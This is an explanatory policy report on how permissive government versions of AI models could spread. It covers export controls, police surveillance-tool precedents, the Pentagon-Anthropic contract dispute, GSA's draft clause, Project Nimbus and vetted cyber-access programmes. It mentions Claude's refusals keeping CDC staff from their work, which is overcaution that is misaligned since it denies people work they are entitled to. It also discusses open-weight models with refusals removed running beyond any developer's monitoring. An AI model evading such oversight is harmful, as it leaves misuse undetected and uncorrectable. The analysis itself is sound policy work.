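The targeting version from the example could therefore go to a British ministry without a licence, but only if its training documents contained no technical data on the Excluded Technology List, which includes data on cluster munitions and many missiles. If even 50 of the 10,000 documents covered these weapons, the developer would have to remove them before training or apply for a licence for the whole model.

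The last row could matter most, because no category was written with language models in mind. If State decided that permissive models needed control, it might well place them in Category XXI, which covers items that fit nowhere else. They would then be excluded automatically unless State chose otherwise.

A model excluded from the exemption could still reach Britain fairly quickly under a licence if the US government wanted Britain to have it. Over three months, the State Department found that about 18 per cent of licence requests for Britain and Australia involved excluded items, and it processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. The exemption mainly removes the government's advance review of each transfer. The exporter checks the conditions itself, so a company that misjudged what its model had learned might send secrets abroad without anyone in government noticing.

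The exemption doesn't let the recipient pass a model on freely. A British department would need American approval to share one with France. State confirmed that a defence article made from technical data exported under the exemption also remains subject to American control. If Britain used the targeting version's technical answers to build its own military model, it would probably need American approval to give that model to anyone outside the partnership. If Britain instead copied only a willingness to answer from the version that refuses less, ITAR would probably not restrict the new model.

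## From federal agencies to local police and private buyers

Export law doesn't restrict what a developer or a federal agency gives to an American police department. Detectives have much the same complaint as soldiers, because a public model may refuse to discuss the drugs, weapons and abuse they deal with every day. There is no public sign that any police department has a permissive government model. A department that got one would almost certainly get access to a hosted model rather than the weights.

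Surveillance technology is the best-documented comparison. It has been moving from national agencies to local ones for about thirty years, and lawsuits have forced the release of many of the records.

### Stingrays

A cell-site simulator is a suitcase-sized device that imitates a mobile phone tower. Phones connect to the tower with the strongest signal, so the device transmits a stronger signal than the real towers, and each nearby phone sends it an identifying number. If the police know a suspect's number, they can trace the signal, sometimes to within six feet. If they don't, they can collect every number in the area and follow the suspect until only one of those numbers is still nearby. Most people call the device a stingray, after a model made by the Harris Corporation of Florida.

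Stingrays were first a military and national security tool. The FBI has used them since at least 1995, according to MuckRock's *Before they could track cell phone data*. The blog United States of Sheeple (2016) cites procurement records showing that Miami police obtained one in 2003 to monitor phones at a trade conference, apparently the earliest local case. Tacoma, Washington, bought its first in 2007. Local police therefore got stingrays about eight to twelve years after the FBI.

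Federal money helped local police catch up. A Justice Department grant paid for Tacoma's first stingray, and homeland security funds covered much of a $251,752 upgrade in 2013. Other departments used counterterrorism grants or seized assets. Gizmodo found that North Carolina's state investigators bought Harris equipment in 2010 with money from a tax on illegal drugs.

That year, Harris was seeking permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio transmitters, to sell to state and local police. The Cato Institute reports that Harris asked for a condition requiring police to coordinate their purchases with the FBI, and that the FCC agreed. The FBI then made each department sign a secrecy agreement before buying. MuckRock reported that the FCC later insisted it had never required such an agreement.

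In 2015 a New York judge ordered the Erie County sheriff to release an unredacted copy of the agreement. The sheriff's office had promised not to reveal anything about its stingray in court beyond the evidence it produced, and to seek dismissal of a case if the FBI asked. The FBI said it had never made such a request, according to Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following* (2015). It may not have needed to, since prosecutors in Tallahassee gave armed robbers probation instead of explaining to a judge how the police had found them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Further Democratization of Stingray*, mentions a case that St. Louis police dropped for the same reason. The US Marshals Service told police around Sarasota, Florida, to attribute stingray evidence to "a confidential source", according to the ACLU of Florida.

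Letters obtained by the privacy researcher Katz-Lacabe (2015) suggest that the FBI used its position mainly to keep stingrays secret, though it could have used it to keep them rare. After Tacoma had signed and Harris had notified the FBI, the FBI wrote that Harris could sell the city's police department "the state-and-local version". Katz-Lacabe told Gizmodo that this version could only track phones, while the federal one could also intercept calls and texts.

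*Stingray Tracking Devices* (2018), a map kept by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 75 state and local agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia that owned stingrays by November 2018. The ACLU knew of 46 in October 2014, so the count grew by about 13 per cent a year, though some of that growth must come from the ACLU learning of older purchases. More agencies use stingrays than own them, because Florida's state police lend their devices to local forces.

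### Phone extraction, surplus equipment and face recognition

Phone-extraction tools spread much further than stingrays. They copy the emails, texts, photos and location history from a phone so that police can search them. Researchers at Upturn, a Washington non-profit, sent more than 110 public records requests and searched government spending and grant databases. Koepke, Weil and colleagues (2020) reported in *Mass Extraction* that police were searching thousands of phones every day. According to Lawfare, Upturn found that at least 2,000 of the country's approximately 18,000 agencies had the tools. That is 11 per cent of agencies, against 0.4 per cent known to own a stingray.

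Price probably explains much of the difference. In 2018 the GrayKey phone-unlocking device cost $15,000 for 300 uses, while a stingray could cost half a million dollars. Police also used phone-unlocking tools for the most ordinary offences, according to Upturn's 2021 slides for NACDL, the association of criminal defence lawyers. A tool that helps with shoplifting cases is easier to justify to a budget committee than one for finding fugitives.

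The Pentagon gives police its surplus equipment under the 1033 programme, which Congress authorised in stages between 1990 and 1997. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Public Information* (2026) puts the total value of this equipment at more than $8.4 billion, based on what the military originally paid, including $164 million in fiscal 2025. More than 8,800 agencies have enrolled, roughly half of those in the country. Tactical vehicles make up less than 1 per cent of transfers and small arms less than 2 per cent, although the programme is famous for armoured vehicles. Police also ask for clothing, tools and office supplies.

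Surplus is the mechanism with the weakest parallel in AI. An army with too many trucks saves money by giving some away, but an agency that stops using Claude Gov has nothing to give away because the model belongs to Anthropic.

Face recognition moved from federal to local officers within months. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had previously limited the technology to ports of entry and child exploitation investigations, according to Vanderbilt Law School. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that ICE officers were using an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. A version for local police, Mobile Identify, appeared in Google's app store on October 30, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. It was gone by early December. Google said it had not removed the app, according to 404 Media's *DHS’s Immigrant-Hunting App Removed from Google Play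 Store*.

In June 2026, 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* published a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document that refers to what seems to be the same app by another name. A local officer photographs someone, and the app compares the face with more than 250 million government records. It then tells the officer either not to detain the person or to contact ICE with a reference code. Federal officers get the person's details directly, so here too the local version provides less information. DHS keeps every photo for 15 years.

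It is unclear whether local police are using the app. The document gives a launch date of September 2025, which NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) treats as a sign that they are, but DHS would not discuss it. The app is apparently for officers whom ICE has deputised to make immigration arrests during their normal duties, and the number who could use it has grown very quickly. ICE's website listed 522 participating agencies in September 2025 and 2,067 in December 2026, according to Ramm's *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (2026).

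Deputising local officers is the most likely way for a permissive model to reach local police. The FBI runs about 200 terrorism task forces, on which local detectives work with federal agents and often hold clearances. If the FBI adopted a permissive model, a detective on a task force might well get an account. The police department wouldn't have to buy the model, and its city council might never hear about it.

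Police misuse of databases suggests that some officers would misuse such accounts too. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 575 cases over three years in which American police forces had disciplined people for looking up former partners, journalists and others without good reason. With about 700,000 officers in the country, that is about 270 cases per million officers a year, and many more must have gone unnoticed. If 2,000 agencies each had 20 accounts on a permissive model (both numbers are invented), the same rate would give about 11 known cases of misuse a year. The police rate is far above the rate of roughly one known spy per million clearance holders, though most of the misuse would be petty and the host would have logs of it.

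### Courts, councils and vendors

Courts and legislatures did more to change how police used stingrays than to reduce the number of departments that had them. In New York, the Legal Aid Society persuaded a judge to exclude stingray evidence from a murder case, Firstpost reported. Several states passed laws requiring a warrant, according to the Miami Herald. Police could still keep the devices but had to get a judge's approval before using them.

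A few local bodies did stop purchases. Santa Clara County in California gave up on buying a stingray in 2015 after failing to agree on contract terms with Harris. The same year, California passed a law requiring most local governments to discuss such purchases in public. Anaheim's council still approved a $755,000 device in a public vote in June 2020, by six votes to none, according to the Center for Human Rights and Privacy (2020). One member abstained to learn more about how the police had used the old device.

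State law has a stronger effect on access to the face-recognition app. California and Illinois bar their police from entering the agreements under which ICE deputises officers, which should prevent them from getting the app. Texas, by contrast, requires sheriffs who run jails to sign an agreement with ICE, though not necessarily the kind that comes with the app.

In 2019 Harris told local police that it would stop selling them stingrays, and it ended updates the next year. In response, at least six agencies turned to a less familiar product, a Canadian-made device called Nyxcell, sold through a company in North Carolina. Gizmodo asked the manufacturer whether Nyxcell could intercept calls and what prevented abuse, but got no answer. The FBI's control had apparently weakened by then too, since a California prosecutor's office had bought a Harris device in 2016 without signing a secrecy agreement.

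### Private buyers

Stingrays also reached people whom neither Harris nor the FBI had chosen. In *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore* (2014), Pell and Soghoian argued that governments were losing their monopoly on the devices, which were becoming cheaper and easier to get. They wanted Congress to fix the weaknesses in phone networks that the devices exploit. They were right about the monopoly, since criminals have now used similar equipment. In 2025 a London court jailed a student who had driven around the city with a fake phone tower in the car, sending fraudulent texts to passers-by.

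Clearview AI is the clearest case of a company selling the same surveillance service to police and private buyers. It built a face-recognition service from billions of photos taken from the web and gave free trials to police officers and company employees, sometimes without their employers' knowledge. In February 2020, BuzzFeed News obtained a client list of about 2,200 organisations, including police forces, federal agencies and the retailers Macy's and Best Buy. The ACLU sued, and a 2022 settlement bars Clearview from giving most private companies in the United States access to its face database. The settlement is workable because customers had only accounts, which Clearview could close.

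Police can also introduce vendors to other buyers. ShotSpotter, whose microphones detect gunfire, credited a police officer in Newark, California, with bringing it the local school district as a customer. According to Katz-Lacabe, the contract was worth $110,389 but cost nothing in the first year, so it never went to the school board for approval. An AI developer that offers free accounts or steep discounts could unintentionally bypass the same kind of check.

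### What states and cities can buy from AI developers

States and cities are already buying AI models. In June 2026 California agreed with Anthropic that state agencies, cities and counties could have Claude at half price, with free training and technical help. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) lists uses such as drafting and summarising documents, shortening waits at the Department of Motor Vehicles and helping the agency that runs Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. State staff also use Claude to find and fix flaws in the state's software. California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) describes a central portal meant to spare each department a long procurement.

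Neither announcement mentions looser refusals. Nothing on the list obviously needs them except perhaps the security work, because someone who looks for flaws in software asks many of the questions an attacker would.

Anthropic also sells Claude for Government, a platform that meets FedRAMP High, the federal security standard for the most sensitive unclassified data. It is separate from Claude Gov, the company's permissive model for national security customers. In September 2026, Anthropic added Fable 5.1, then its newest general model, to Claude for Government. Teresa Carlson, who runs the company's public sector business, said any agency that needs FedRAMP High could use it. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Carlson mentioned separate plans to offer Mythos and Opus in classified settings.

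OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, when the company already had some 90,000 users at more than 3,500 federal, state and local agencies. Agencies run it in their own part of Microsoft's cloud, which helps them meet rules such as the FBI's for handling criminal records, but they don't hold the model's weights. Google sells Gemini to states and cities with its office software. Both companies have advertised security and hosting for these products rather than a greater willingness to answer requests.

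No state or local product is publicly known to include loosened refusals. This is only moderately strong evidence that none exists, because developers don't always announce such changes. For example, Anthropic's work to make ordinary Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention became public through a court order rather than a company announcement. A state health department with the same problem could ask for the same help, and a police force could ask for a model that wouldn't refuse to read a drug dealer's messages.

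The California agreement differs from the stingray case because the state didn't need federal help. Police needed that help to get stingrays because the devices were expensive, secret and subject to an FBI condition. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* points out that California signed while the Trump administration was restricting Anthropic's best models and calling the company a supply chain risk. A police chief who wants a more permissive model can likewise ask the developer directly, or buy a product from a contractor that has done so. Since 2024, Axon, which makes police body cameras, has sold a program that uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports.

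Federal use could still matter as a precedent. A developer that has already built a version for soldiers can adapt it for detectives at little cost, and its salespeople can tell a hesitant city attorney that the Pentagon uses the model. Harris's state-and-local version suggests that developers might remove some abilities before selling to police. An AI developer could let a police model discuss drug synthesis in evidence files but keep the public model's refusals on cyberattacks. If tested, such a model would be safer to pass on than the military version.

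### Taking a tool back

A police department that owns a stingray can go on using it whatever Harris or the FBI later decides. Harris could only stop the updates and wait for phone networks to change. A developer can cut off a hosted model the same day, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. The other tools fall between these two:

| Tool | What local agencies received | Agencies | Who can take it back |
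|---|---|---|---|
| Stingray | A device | At least 75 owned one (2018) | Nobody, though it goes out of date |
| Phone-extraction tool | Equipment and software | At least 2,000 (2020) | Nobody, though the vendor can stop updates |
| 1033 equipment | Surplus goods | More than 8,800 enrolled (2026) | The Pentagon, for controlled items |
| ICE's local face-recognition app | Access to federal records | Up to 2,067 (December 2026) | DHS |
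| Claude in California | Access to a commercial model | Open to every state agency, city and county | Anthropic |

The 1033 programme is a partial exception to the rule that nobody can recall a device. The Pentagon still owns the controlled items, such as weapons and armoured vehicles, according to Police Funding Database's *About these data*. After President Obama banned some kinds of equipment in 2015, police had to return more than 100 tracked armoured vehicles. The recall worked because the Pentagon had a list of who held what and a police force can't secretly copy an armoured vehicle. A list would not help much with a file of model weights, because whoever holds the file can secretly copy it.

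Removing the face-recognition app from an app store does not delete it from officers' phones. DHS could still disable every copy by refusing its queries, since the 250 million records are on government servers. But DHS has little reason to do so, because it wants local police to help with deportations. The ability to withdraw a tool is useful only if whoever has that ability is willing to use it, and a developer with thousands of paying police customers might be slow to do so.

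Police could also find another supplier, as they did when Harris left the market. A department that lost a permissive hosted model could download an open-weight one with its refusals removed and run it on its own server. The model would be less capable, but no developer could monitor it or switch it off.

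## Other customers asking for the same relaxations

A customer that wants a more permissive model can ask for what another customer already has. In this way, contract terms spread first, and looser safeguards sometimes spread with them.

A concession to one customer can create pressure in two ways. That customer can press the developer's rivals to match it, by telling a holdout that everyone else has agreed, and other customers can ask the developer for equal treatment. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a well-documented case of the first kind of pressure, but there is much less evidence of the second.

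### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic began making exceptions long before the dispute. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns, a use its usage policy otherwise restricted. It kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy also permitted offensive cyber operations. Two prohibitions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

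The Pentagon wanted those removed too. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include such a clause. At the time Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified networks, and the Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI to add theirs. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that xAI had accepted the term at any classification level. A senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, but people close to the talks were less sure.

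Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026 and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI had signed a classified contract that allowed "all lawful purposes". Google, which had reportedly accepted the clause for unclassified work by February, made a classified agreement in April.

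On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label exists mainly to keep foreign spies and saboteurs out of government systems, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* notes that officials had never before used it in this way against an American company. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave most of the reasons, including that Anthropic had refused the contract term and could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

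Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors not do business with Anthropic.

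Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever.

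The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the opinions were protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Another developer thinking of refusing that term would find the second ruling much more alarming, because it could lose its military business even if it kept quiet about AI policy.

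Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands for now, and the Pentagon has moved most or all of its classified work to other models. Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic again.

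### What OpenAI accepted and what it excluded

OpenAI's agreement contains the phrase that Anthropic rejected, but OpenAI also set three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. It says it enforces them by running the model only in the cloud, keeping control of its safeguards, and involving staff with security clearances.

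The contract wording is weaker than the red lines. Under the text OpenAI published, the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if the law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy says a human must be in control. This clause doesn't require human control where those rules don't. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. That is fairly convincing for the directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date, but less so for surveillance, where the contract mostly names statutes that Congress has amended many times.

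The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points to a similar difference between what the two companies asked for. Anthropic wanted human oversight of autonomous weapons, which means someone is involved before the weapon fires. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of human responsibility for the use of force, and a commander can take responsibility afterwards.

After heavy criticism of the first version of the agreement, Altman went back to Michael to change it. The amendment prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. Axios' *Scoop* explains that the earlier text mentioned only "private information", which would have left purchased location and browsing records available. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

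The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract and would need a new agreement to do so. This limit matters because the NSA's lawful work includes collecting foreign communications on a huge scale, so "all lawful uses" would permit much more there than in an army logistics office. But the NSA could still ask for the same terms later, and its lawyers could start from a contract that OpenAI has already signed with the NSA's parent department.

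OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and Altman kept pressing for this after the deal. A common contract with OpenAI's conditions could have protected other developers, since each could have insisted on the cloud-only rule and on control of its own safeguards. Other suppliers granted the same permission, but apparently without a common set of conditions. Google, for one, reportedly gave up some control of its safeguards in its April agreement.

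### How one supplier's concession weakens the others

A customer that needs only one supplier to say yes has a large advantage. Suppose each of n suppliers would refuse a term with probability q, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one accepts is

P = 1 − qⁿ

If each supplier has a 70 per cent chance of refusing (an invented figure), a customer with only one possible supplier has a 30 per cent chance of getting the term. With four possible suppliers, the chance rises to 76 per cent, even though each supplier is still just as likely to refuse.

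Suppliers don't decide independently, however, and the Pentagon seems to have understood this. According to Axios, one person involved admitted that clashing with Anthropic helped set the tone for the Pentagon's talks with its three rivals. If one supplier has refused and each of the remaining three is still 70 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that at least one agrees is 66 per cent. If punishing the first supplier lowers each one's likelihood of refusing to 40 per cent, that chance rises to 94 per cent.

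Anthropic says that being punished with the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It also lost its best bargaining position. In February a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude on classified systems would be massively disruptive, but by September that work was nearly finished, and Michael was calling dependence on one model a mistake. "So the number one idea is to get multiple models," Michael told reporters, in remarks that Vincent recorded. This makes practical sense because the leading model changes every few months, but a customer already running three models can also drop any one that refuses.

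The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal threat to the commercial one. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, makes the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the majority's reading, a company that openly enforces limits in its contract may count as manipulating its own product. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former US officials told the court the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

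These people all wanted the court to change its mind, so they may exaggerate. The Pentagon is unlikely to blacklist its last good supplier over a minor clause. But FASCSA gives the heads of other federal agencies authority similar to Hegseth's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection, in its petition, to "virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others)". A civilian department that wanted the Pentagon's terms could therefore make the same threat, though it would have to identify a risk to its own systems.

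### The General Services Administration's clause

In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause on AI systems. This clause is the best evidence that another customer wanted the same terms. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden the developer's usage policy wherever the two conflicted.

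GSA went further than the Pentagon's phrase and said the system must not refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, however. A host would probably have had to switch off filters that enforced the supplier's own rules, while refusals trained into the weights could stay. Refusals required by law would presumably have stayed too, since they aren't discretionary.

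The clause would have made more difference for some models than for others. On the veterans' military questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5 per cent and returned a blank for 12.8 per cent. If filters caused all the blanks and training caused all the refusals, the clause would have affected just over a quarter of those failures (12.8 of 46.3 percentage points). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97 per cent and returned no blanks, so the clause would have changed almost nothing. An agency that wanted answers to more of these questions would still have needed a specially trained version.

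The draft would also have applied to customers outside the federal government. GSA defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through it under two sections of federal law, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology from GSA's main catalogue. A police department might then have claimed a licence modelled on the Pentagon's without negotiating anything itself. But any version a developer customised under such a contract would have been for the government's exclusive use, so the developer couldn't have resold it to a bank or a foreign ministry.

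Industry objected, and GSA withdrew most of this. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the March draft with a revision published in June, which limits the licence to commercially available features and to the purposes set out in each contract or order. That gives an agency little basis for demanding a model that refuses less than the ordinary one. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes. GSA (2026) published the revision for comment before deciding on any further action, and does not seem to have issued a final clause.

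It is less clear whether the Pentagon's demand caused the GSA draft. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the two together but shows only that they came close in time. The wording is so similar that coincidence seems unlikely, though both agencies answer to the same president, so both may reflect one customer's policy. The draft also carried out an earlier order against ideological bias in AI, and officials who disliked what they saw as political refusals could have written the sentence about "discretionary policies" without thinking of the Pentagon.

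The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got Anthropic's help with Claude's refusals, probably because they were keeping its staff from doing their jobs. Nothing public suggests that the agency cited a military contract. This complicates the argument from precedent, since customers with the same problem may make the same request independently. A clear case of precedent would be an agency that cited another's contract or asked for a permission it had little use for. No such case is public, but few negotiations are made public.

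### Project Nimbus

Israel obtained some very similar terms years before the Pentagon's demand. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, which The Wire republished, made the terms public in October 2025 using leaked Finance Ministry documents.

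Under the contract, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use their cloud services, or suspend or withdraw their access. Android Authority reports that this holds even if Israel is found to have violated the companies' terms of service. According to a Guardian report quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the companies must also secretly alert Israel through coded payments if a foreign court obtains Israeli data. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

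Google had often answered criticism by pointing to its acceptable use rules. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) had already reported that Google's general terms of service don't cover the Nimbus contract. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about Nimbus in 2024. More than a year and a half later, it said that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply but taken no meaningful action.

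Microsoft, which supplied the same customer without such a contract, ended some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025. It had confirmed that the unit broke Microsoft's terms by storing civilian surveillance data, including recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Amazon's looser terms made Microsoft's refusal much less effective.

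Nimbus shows that a country much smaller than the United States, with far less to spend, could get two of the world's largest companies to give up the right to enforce their own policies. Israel was choosing among competing suppliers for a large contract, which probably mattered more than any precedent. Nimbus doesn't show that concessions spread from one government to another. It can't have followed the Pentagon's example, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon or anyone else used it as a model.

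Nimbus is also a contract for computing, and none of its published terms requires a language model to refuse fewer requests. A unit could run an open-weight model with its refusals removed on the servers it rents, and neither Google nor Amazon would have a contractual right to object.

### Access for vetted customers

Many private companies have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A bank's security team needs to know how an attacker would break into its systems, but a public model may refuse to explain this. Developers now loosen some safeguards for customers they have vetted.

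Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to the public. Mythos has weaker ones, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use it. The two can share weights because much of the difference can lie in filters and monitoring.

Government security teams can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, according to the company's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), published on November 30. The owner or administrator of the agency's account applies on the team's behalf. An approved team can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work on an Amazon cloud that US citizens operate, and can also use the model with material that falls under ITAR.

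Such a model has many legitimate uses. Some of the organisations with early access found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in 12 days, which the firm says would normally have taken a larger team several months. The reason for vetting is that each of those software flaws would have been just as useful to an attacker who found it first.

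OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has more levels. Individuals can qualify for the first by verifying their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. OpenAI still forbids these users to steal data or test systems without permission. The smaller group that gets the most permissive version will have to provide stronger evidence of who they are and what they do.

Vetted access replaces individual favours with set conditions. This makes it easier for a developer to refuse a company, because it can explain which conditions the company doesn't meet. But it also encourages access to grow, since any company that meets the conditions can expect the same treatment as the last one that did. Mythos began with about 50 organisations, and by November any organisation in the right field could apply.

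Growth matters because no vetting is perfect. Suppose that one approved organisation in 1,000 is a front for criminals or a foreign intelligence service (an invented figure). The chance that at least one has got in is then:

| Approved organisations | Chance of at least one bad one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A developer running a programme of the last size mentioned should assume that it has admitted someone it shouldn't have, and rely on monitoring to catch them. This is possible because customers can use the model but don't have a copy of it, so the developer can read the logs, limit what each account does and close accounts. Anthropic can't do any of this with the Pentagon's copy of Claude Gov.

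### Whether suppliers can tell customers apart

The usual reply to the argument from precedent is that customers differ. A developer can relax a restriction for the Pentagon and keep it for a bank, because the Pentagon has legal powers that the bank lacks, answers to Congress, and employs people with clearances. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate.

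The arrangements differ a good deal in how much they leave to the supplier's judgement:

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What the supplier loosens | Can the supplier end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classified contract | The Pentagon, except its intelligence agencies | Usage policy | Yes, if the Pentagon breaks the terms |
| GSA's March 2026 draft | Anyone entitled to buy through GSA | Usage policy, and probably filters | Not during the contract |
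| Project Nimbus | Israeli government bodies, including the military | Terms of service | No |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that Anthropic approves | Cyber safeguards | Presumably |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Defenders whom OpenAI has vetted | Filters, and training for a smaller group | Yes |

Legal authority distinguishes governments from private buyers very well. The law lets some military units break into foreign computers but doesn't let banks do it, so a developer can supply an attack tool to the military and refuse it to a bank without being inconsistent. Legal authority is much less useful for distinguishing between government customers, because the NSA, the FBI and Britain's signals intelligence agency all have legal powers of their own. Once the standard is "all lawful uses", each of them can claim to meet it.

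Oversight is a weaker test, because the developer often can't see whether it works. In February, one Axios source said Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's work to be confident that the Pentagon was following its policies, while another source doubted this. The court record later supported the second source. If a developer can't observe how its first customer behaves, it has little evidence for telling a second customer that the second customer's oversight isn't good enough.

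Vetting works best on people and companies. Anthropic can check whether an applicant runs a hospital's security team, but it can't vet the French army the same way. It would have to rely on the French government's word or on the US government's approval.

Suppliers have refused some requests. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop two prohibitions. OpenAI kept its models off devices in the field and, by its own account, removed a draft clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit. So a developer that makes a concession to one customer isn't bound by that precedent to make it to others.

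Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon permissive terms, but the Pentagon got them from three other companies. The GSA draft had a different outcome because contractors objected together and through their trade associations while the agency was asking for comments, so no single company had to risk its business by refusing. The Pentagon negotiated with each developer separately and mostly in secret, and a civilian agency or foreign ministry that wants the same terms could negotiate the same way.

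## How government tuning could reach commercial models

A permissive government model could also affect a developer's other customers if work on it changes the models sold to them. Trained behaviour could spread this way even if the weights, accounts and contracts stayed where they were. No developer is publicly known to have let this happen. The evidence consists of a few contract clauses and a growing number of experiments, mostly on small models, in which behaviour passed from one model to another without anyone putting it in the training material.

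### What the 2025 contracts provide for

When the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, one of its aims was to help the companies understand national security needs, according to GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*. All four contracts, which The Intercept obtained, provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The companies may receive test datasets and briefings meant "to inform development / release of technologies". They also advise the Pentagon on strategy, and their engineers and policy experts run tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, with officials.

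The Pentagon hoped this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses including cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Frontier models are among the most advanced available, and developers normally sell them to the public too. The phrase could therefore mean that the companies would use what they learn from the military to improve their general models, or that they would refine only the prototypes the contracts paid for.

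Neither interpretation has to involve refusals, since a model that misreads an intelligence report needs refinement as much as one that refuses to read it. The Intercept did not report that any company had trained a commercial model on Pentagon material, or that any clause forbade doing so. The government redacted much of the text, so either could be true.

### Reusing examples and tests

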